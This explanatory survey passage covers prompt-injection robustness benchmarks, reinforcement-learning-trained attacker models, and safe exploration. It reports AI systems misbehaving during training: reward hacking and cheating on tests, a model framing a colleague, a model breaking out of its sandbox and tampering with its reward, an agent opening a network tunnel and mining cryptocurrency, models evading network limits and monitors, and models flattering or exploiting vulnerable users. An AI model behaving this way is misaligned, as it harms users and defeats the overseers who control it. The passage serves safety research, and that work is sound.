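In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results on a later Gray Swan benchmark, built from 1,130 human-written attacks that had worked well across different models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, almost the same as against GPT-5.5 (20.8 percent), and 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included some.

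The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted these figures approvingly. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), he wrote that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Penn State and Purdue trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write indirect injections and used it to attack the two smaller GPT-5.6 models. They evaluated it on 560 test cases. The table compares their results with Gray Swan's and OpenAI's. The OpenAI figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). All figures are attack success rates, so lower is better.

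| Model | GPT-Red, per attempt | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Yin and colleagues, within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% | 93.8% |

The columns are based on different numbers of attempts, so only the order of the models can be compared across them. Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three, did slightly better than the others against GPT-Red and much worse against the other attackers. One possible explanation is that even a small model can learn to recognise the attacks it trains on, while resisting unfamiliar attacks takes more general ability. The differences in the first column are small, though, and OpenAI has not published an explanation.

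The number of attempts also matters. A single attempt from Gray Swan's set succeeded against Sol 3.1 percent of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20 percent of the time. If every scenario carried the same risk, the rate for 15 attempts would be about 38 percent. The lower rate suggests that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others.

### When the attacker has nothing to learn from

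Yin and colleagues' attacker also had the problem of uniform groups at first. When the researchers trained it directly against Terra or Luna, every attack failed, so every rollout earned the same reward.

They were already using an algorithm designed for scarce rewards, which *PISmith* (2026) introduced after analysing why ordinary GRPO struggles when few injections work. The algorithm gives the attacker a bonus for randomness that grows as successes become rarer, and gives more weight to the successes that do occur. Against GPT-5-nano, a weaker target, PISmith's attacker succeeded on 95 percent of first attempts, compared with 11 percent for ordinary GRPO. Against the GPT-5.6 models, the extra randomness never produced a success to learn from.

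The solution was to train the attacker against a series of increasingly robust models. Before each step, the researchers checked that the attacker sometimes succeeded against the next model, so that some groups would contain both successes and failures. An attacker that started against too weak a model had a 1.4 percent success rate against Luna within ten attempts, compared with 87.5 percent for one that started against a better-chosen model.

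The resulting attacker also worked on models it had never trained against. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in 47.3 percent of cases against GPT-6 Luna and in 21.8 to 95.4 percent of cases against five other models. A developer could likewise use an attacker trained against other models when a defender has become too robust for a new attacker to begin succeeding. OpenAI avoided much of this difficulty by starting with a very capable model and including older, weaker defenders in training.

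### Trained attackers at other laboratories

*PIPETTE* (2026) reports that companies commonly pair automated red-teaming with training on the resulting attacks. It also notes that recent methods reward differences in surface wording to discourage attackers from repeating themselves. The GFlowNet experiments showed that different wording does not guarantee a different attack.

Anthropic tests its models with Shade, a Gray Swan attacker that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight. For coding tasks, Gray Swan optimised the attacker on earlier models and then ran it 200 times on each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56 percent of attempts against Opus 5 with extended thinking, down from 7.03 percent against the previous Opus model. But it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 23 for the previous model. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks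 can give a false sense of security, and this warning also applies to the Gray Swan benchmark.

OpenAI continued the GPT-Red approach with its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the failure rate on GPT-Red's indirect injections fell from 3.77 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21 percent for Astra, an eighteenfold improvement. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0 to 8.5 percent, about a threefold improvement. The Gray Swan test used Astra with safeguards enabled, so the model's own improvement may be smaller. Even so, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra made clear progress on attacks that GPT-Red did not write.

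Astra also did better on prompts that seek disallowed content. OpenAI tested it on a fixed set of prompts from attackers such as GPT-Red, and it refused at high rates. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not contributed to training. Astra also resisted multi-turn attackers better than earlier models, although those attackers were quite different from those used in training. OpenAI credits its robustness training, but Astra differs from GPT-5.6 in many other ways, including its pretraining data.

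## When exploration makes a model less safe

The methods described so far make unsafe outputs more common during training so that a model can learn to avoid them. This creates three risks. Someone could leak or steal the unsafe material, including any model built to produce it, such as RePULSe's proposal model. An unsafe output could mistakenly receive a high reward, so that training makes it more likely. And if the model is an agent that can run code or reach a network, its actions could affect something outside the training environment.

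These risks need different precautions. A dangerous answer in a training log harms nobody until someone reads it, and a judge can still give it a low score. An agent's action takes effect before any judge scores it, so a low score may make the agent less likely to repeat the action but can't undo it.

### Safe exploration

Researchers worried about harmful actions during training long before language models could work as agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) calls this the problem of safe exploration. An agent sometimes has to try actions that don't seem best given what it knows, so that it can learn from the results. In a video game, the worst outcome is a lower score or a lost life, but a robot helicopter can crash. Some bad actions also leave an agent in a state it can't get out of.

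Common exploration methods choose some actions at random or treat untried actions optimistically, without accounting for danger. A little prior knowledge often helps avoid that danger. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of learning about tigers by buying a book instead of a tiger. It also warns that a consistent exploration strategy could do more harm than random actions. Similarly, a language model sampled at a very high temperature mostly produces nonsense, while an agent can carry out a bad plan through a long series of working commands.

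Engineers can program a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. For more complicated tasks, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* considers several alternatives:

- learning from demonstrations, which reduces the need to explore
- practising in simulation
- keeping the agent where even its worst action does limited or reversible harm
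- allowing only actions from which a trusted policy could recover

People could also check risky actions, but the agent may take too many or act too fast for them to check every one. The agent would then have to judge which actions to refer to a person, and find something safe to do while it waited.

Training a chat model is already a kind of simulation, because no real user receives the answers. The main danger is a reward that favours the wrong answers.

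### Three environments that reward harmful advice

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* examines this danger in 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model with GRPO in three environments with two types of simulated user. "Gameable" users want approval for a harmful choice or for their political views, while the others want sound advice or a balanced answer. The reward is a Llama model's prediction, from 1 to 10, of how satisfied the user would be with each response.

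| Environment | Situation | Sign that a user is gameable | Harmful exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | A therapy chatbot talks to someone with an existing problem, such as heavy drinking | The prompt lists traits such as being easily persuaded | Encouraging the behaviour |
| Action Advice | A general chatbot talks to someone considering a harmful habit for the first time | The user writes as if seeking approval | Encouraging the behaviour |
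| Political Question-Answer | A general chatbot discusses politics | The user writes as if firmly committed to an ideology | Repeating the user's views |

A different judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gives each response a harmful exploitation score, or HEX, from 1 to 10. In the two advice environments, HEX measures how strongly the response encourages the problematic behaviour. In the political one, it measures agreement with the user's politics. The main measure is the difference between the average scores for gameable and non-gameable users at training step $t$:

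$$\text{HEX}_{\text{gap}}(t) = \text{HEX}_{G}(t) - \text{HEX}_{NG}(t)$$

The gap measures selective exploitation rather than overall harm, so a model that gives everyone equally bad advice has a gap of zero. The researchers compare models by the largest gap each reaches during 300 training steps. They also rated 150 responses themselves, and the judge's ratings matched theirs about as well as their ratings matched one another's.

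A model can earn high reward through harmful responses, but it doesn't need them. In both advice environments, responses that asked the user questions tended to earn more, and responses with cautions or refusals earned less. A model could therefore please gameable users by showing interest in them instead of encouraging their harmful behaviour.

### Why similar models ended far apart

In Therapy Talk, the 4-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5 all started with a HEX gap of zero. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models exploited gameable users much less than the two smallest versions did. The 4-billion-parameter model's gap did not increase during the first half of training, but then it rose sharply and ended above those of the two smallest models. The researchers suggest that safety training at first suppressed exploitation in this model, and that once this protection failed,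 the model's greater ability helped it exploit users more effectively.

The earlier model with two outcomes and one adjustable number produces the same pattern of delay and sudden growth. If the reward favours the unsafe outcome, the equation for its probability changes sign:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2$$

Going from 0.1 to 1 percent takes about 900 units of time, from 1 to 10 percent about 95, and from 10 to 50 percent about 13. GRPO's normalisation shortens these times, but growth is still slow at first and then fast.

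This also suggests how models can look alike at the start. If a model has a 1 percent chance of producing an exploit in each response, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 samples will contain no examples of it. But each training run included about 300 prompts from gameable users, with five responses to each, so the exploit would appear about 15 times even at its initial rate. If it pleased the simulated user while the other four responses in its group all earned the same lower reward, it would get an advantage of +2 and the others −0.5. Each such update would make the exploit more likely to appear again. A second model with a one-in-a-million chance of producing the same exploit would look just as safe in the 100 samples, but would almost certainly never produce it in training.

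The researchers drew 100 samples from each model before training. The initial gaps had no statistically significant correlation with model size, although the final gaps did. They also measured the probability each model assigned, before training, to harmful responses compared with safe ones. Within a model family, more capable models usually assigned harmful responses a lower relative probability, even in the environments where such models exploited users more after training.

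### When earlier safety training helped

To find the source of the protection in Therapy Talk, the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter base models, which had not been instruction-tuned. Both developed large HEX gaps, comparable to those of the smallest chat models, while chat models with about 7 billion parameters showed little or no exploitation. Size alone therefore does not explain the protection. The researchers credit safety training, which is plausible, but instruction tuning also changes a model in other ways.

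The exploration filter, described earlier as an obstacle, is useful here because a model that almost never produces unsafe outputs is rarely rewarded for one, even when the reward would be high.

In the other two environments, larger models exploited users more. The rank correlation between size and the largest HEX gap was −0.84 in Therapy Talk, +0.81 in Action Advice and +0.72 in the political environment. To find out why Therapy Talk differed, the researchers changed Action Advice step by step to resemble it. Telling the model it was a therapy chatbot was enough to remove the positive correlation. Adding explicit descriptions of the user's vulnerability had a small and unreliable effect. The correlation came close to Therapy Talk's only when gameable and non-gameable users no longer differed in writing style.

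Larger models thus seem better at responding to an explicit reason for caution, but also at detecting and exploiting a user's wish for approval. The paper's title attributes the change of direction to safety training, but Therapy Talk is the only environment in which the researchers trained base models, so it is unknown whether safety training itself did harm in the others.

The training method may matter too. An earlier study with similar environments sampled 160 conversations, one per prompt, and trained on the ten best and ten worst. A very unusual harmful response could enter training this way if the simulated user liked it. The researchers argue that GRPO keeps more of the original model's caution because it compares only a few responses to the same prompt. They ran only GRPO, so they did not test this claim.

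If they are right, larger groups, higher temperatures and trained searches for failures all weaken this protection. That is safe as long as the judge gives the discovered failures low scores. With a faulty judge, the same methods would find exploits sooner and training would reinforce them. Even when unsafe text is rewarded on purpose, it can dominate training, as harmful reasoning did in SEAR's first version. Researchers have also asked whether a model could resist training by controlling what it explores.

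### Unsafe searches after harmless training

A model can become less safe even if every training question is harmless. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained four chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions using a search tool. The reward depended on a correct final answer and the right output format. They then gave the models harmful requests from four standard test sets and had a judge model rate the safety of each search query.

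With no other intervention, the trained Qwen and Llama models scored within one point of the original chat models on refusal. The trained models often turned a harmful request into a harmless search, such as one for the legal consequences of a crime. But when it could search the web, the trained Llama model still issued harmful queries in 57.1 percent of cases.

The difference was larger when the researchers used a short instruction or prefill to make the models search before they could refuse. Search safety was then up to about 69 percent lower in the trained models than in the original chat models. A trained model often made several harmful searches, each about a different step of the request, while an original chat model might make one safe search and stop. Even prefilling a refusal before the search did not reliably prevent harmful searches.

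Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to the reward for accurate answers, which favours queries that closely follow the question. Over 200 training steps, the models got better at answering harmless questions, but their searches under the trigger became less safe. GRPO reduced safety more than PPO did, perhaps because it gives equal credit to every token of a successful rollout.

The exploration filter offers little protection here, because the model doesn't have to discover a harmful output during training. Searching for exactly what the user asked works well on the training questions and is dangerous only when the request is harmful. Checking the training rollouts for unsafe text would probably not reveal the problem either.

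Yang and colleagues found a direction in the models' activations that separates safer from more harmful searches. They reduced the reward when a query moved towards the harmful end. This restored the original level of search safety within 200 steps without reducing accuracy, and added 0.3 percent to the computation. Training still used only harmless questions, although finding the direction required 600 harmful requests.

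The original level is a modest target, because the trigger also made the original chat models less safe. In one of the tests used to find the direction, the original Qwen model averaged only 36.1 out of 100 for search safety.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in its own coding environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. This kind of cheating is known as reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. The models first learned about the cheats, either from hints in the prompt or from further training on artificial documents that described them. They then went through reinforcement learning on programming tasks that allowed those cheats.

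In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models. They used programming problems with three ways to pass the tests without solving the task. When the prompt described the cheats but asked the models not to use them, all four models still learned to cheat under most settings. When the models knew about the cheats only from about 70,000 artificial documents, the two OLMo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-oss models did not.

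The OLMo runs with documents also needed more exploration, so Golechha and colleagues used larger groups and a looser limit on updates that make an output more likely. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, reports similar difficulty. Models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for cheats. Both results fit the idea that a model's usual outputs limit what training can reinforce.

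Cheating did not consistently spread to other behaviour. One 7-billion-parameter OLMo model tried to frame a colleague in 65 percent of trials of one test, and its average misalignment rate across all the tests was 12.8 percent. But a comparison model trained the same way with the cheats disabled also became slightly misaligned. The misalignment rate of the 120-billion-parameter GPT-oss model rose little with hints and fell when the researchers combined hints and documents.

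Unexpectedly, some models trained with a KL penalty learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Keeping a policy close to its starting point may therefore make cheating harder to notice.

In a larger experiment, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic deliberately trained a model comparable to its Opus models on 80 real environments that an earlier model had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In tests where another language model simulated every tool, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other computer systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the model before this training nor several released models behaved as badly, which is good evidence that the flawed environments caused much of the change.

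An ideal warning system would identify likely exploits before training reinforces them. EleutherAI tried to estimate how often very rare exploits occur by importance sampling, using openings that made them more common. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude, but their trend correctly predicted which kinds of exploits would emerge. EleutherAI has not yet tested the method in reinforcement learning runs. A deliberate search for rare outputs might reveal risks that a hundred ordinary samples may miss.

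### When an agent's action leaves the training environment

The clearest reported case of outside effects comes from ROME, an open agent model trained to write software and carry out other multi-step tasks. According to its technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), the first warning came when a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal network resources, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

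The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the alerts returned at irregular intervals across several runs. When the team compared the alert times with the training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself.

In the most serious case, the agent opened a tunnel to an outside address, which could have let someone there bypass the firewall. It also used the project's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. No prompt included instructions to do either, and the tasks did not require it.

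The account doesn't state how many incidents there were or whether these actions earned a reward. It describes the actions as side effects of tool use during reinforcement learning, but the agent could have tried them while exploring, without training having made them more likely. This distinction matters less for the effect on outside systems, since a tunnel is dangerous even if the agent opens it only once.

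Agents have also reached outside resources as a shortcut. *Section 4a*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05 percent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent. That is about 500 attempts and 100 successes per million episodes. If a shortcut earns a higher reward than the other rollouts for the same task, training will reinforce it unless the grading catches the violation. In September 2026, Anthropic also assessed four incidents in which Claude models reached real outside systems, but these happened in misconfigured cybersecurity tests, not during training.

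### Safeguards and their costs

Isolation is the most direct protection against outside effects. A training environment can block network access by default, limit what each agent can reach, and keep credentials outside. Separate layers are useful because any one can fail. ROME's training platform had network rules for each sandbox, yet the team learned of the problem from the cloud provider's firewall.

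A monitor can add another layer of protection by checking an agent's commands before they run. Anthropic built one that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Monitoring is harder during reinforcement learning, because if being caught lowers the reward, the agent may learn to avoid detection instead of staying within its limits. Anthropic later adapted its monitor for reinforcement learning, and says it made changes to avoid encouraging such evasion.

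Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built this system. By the end of August 2026, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or a newer monitor. Isolation can also make training less realistic. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because simulations can't capture every complex situation.

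Developers can deal with flawed rewards by filtering out the training environments that contain them. In spring 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month to rebuild the system and check the environments. It flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for problems including exploitable rewards and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. Earlier that year, it had discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to imagined reviewers and adding excessive disclaimers to satisfy an honesty reward. The checking was imperfect because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

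A developer can also filter individual rollouts, but discarding every unsafe one would remove the contrast between safe and unsafe rollouts that the model learns from. A better filter would remove unsafe rollouts only when they have a positive advantage. It would still need a second judge to detect the unsafe rollouts that the first one missed.

When a method deliberately rewards harmful text, a cap like SEAR's can limit how extreme that text becomes. A lower cap should reduce the risk but also give the policy less practice at recovering from seriously harmful reasoning. A cap helps only if the developer knows which part of the reward encourages harm. The reward in Therapy Talk had no such part, because it measured only how satisfied the user would be.

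Restricting access, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, limits the damage that harmful models and samples could do, but it makes independent checks harder. Golechha and colleagues had no access to Claude's weights or the details of Anthropic's training environments, so they could not do the follow-up work they had planned on how reward hacking leads to misalignment. They had to rebuild the experiment with open models, and they published their code and some of the trained models so that others could study the results.
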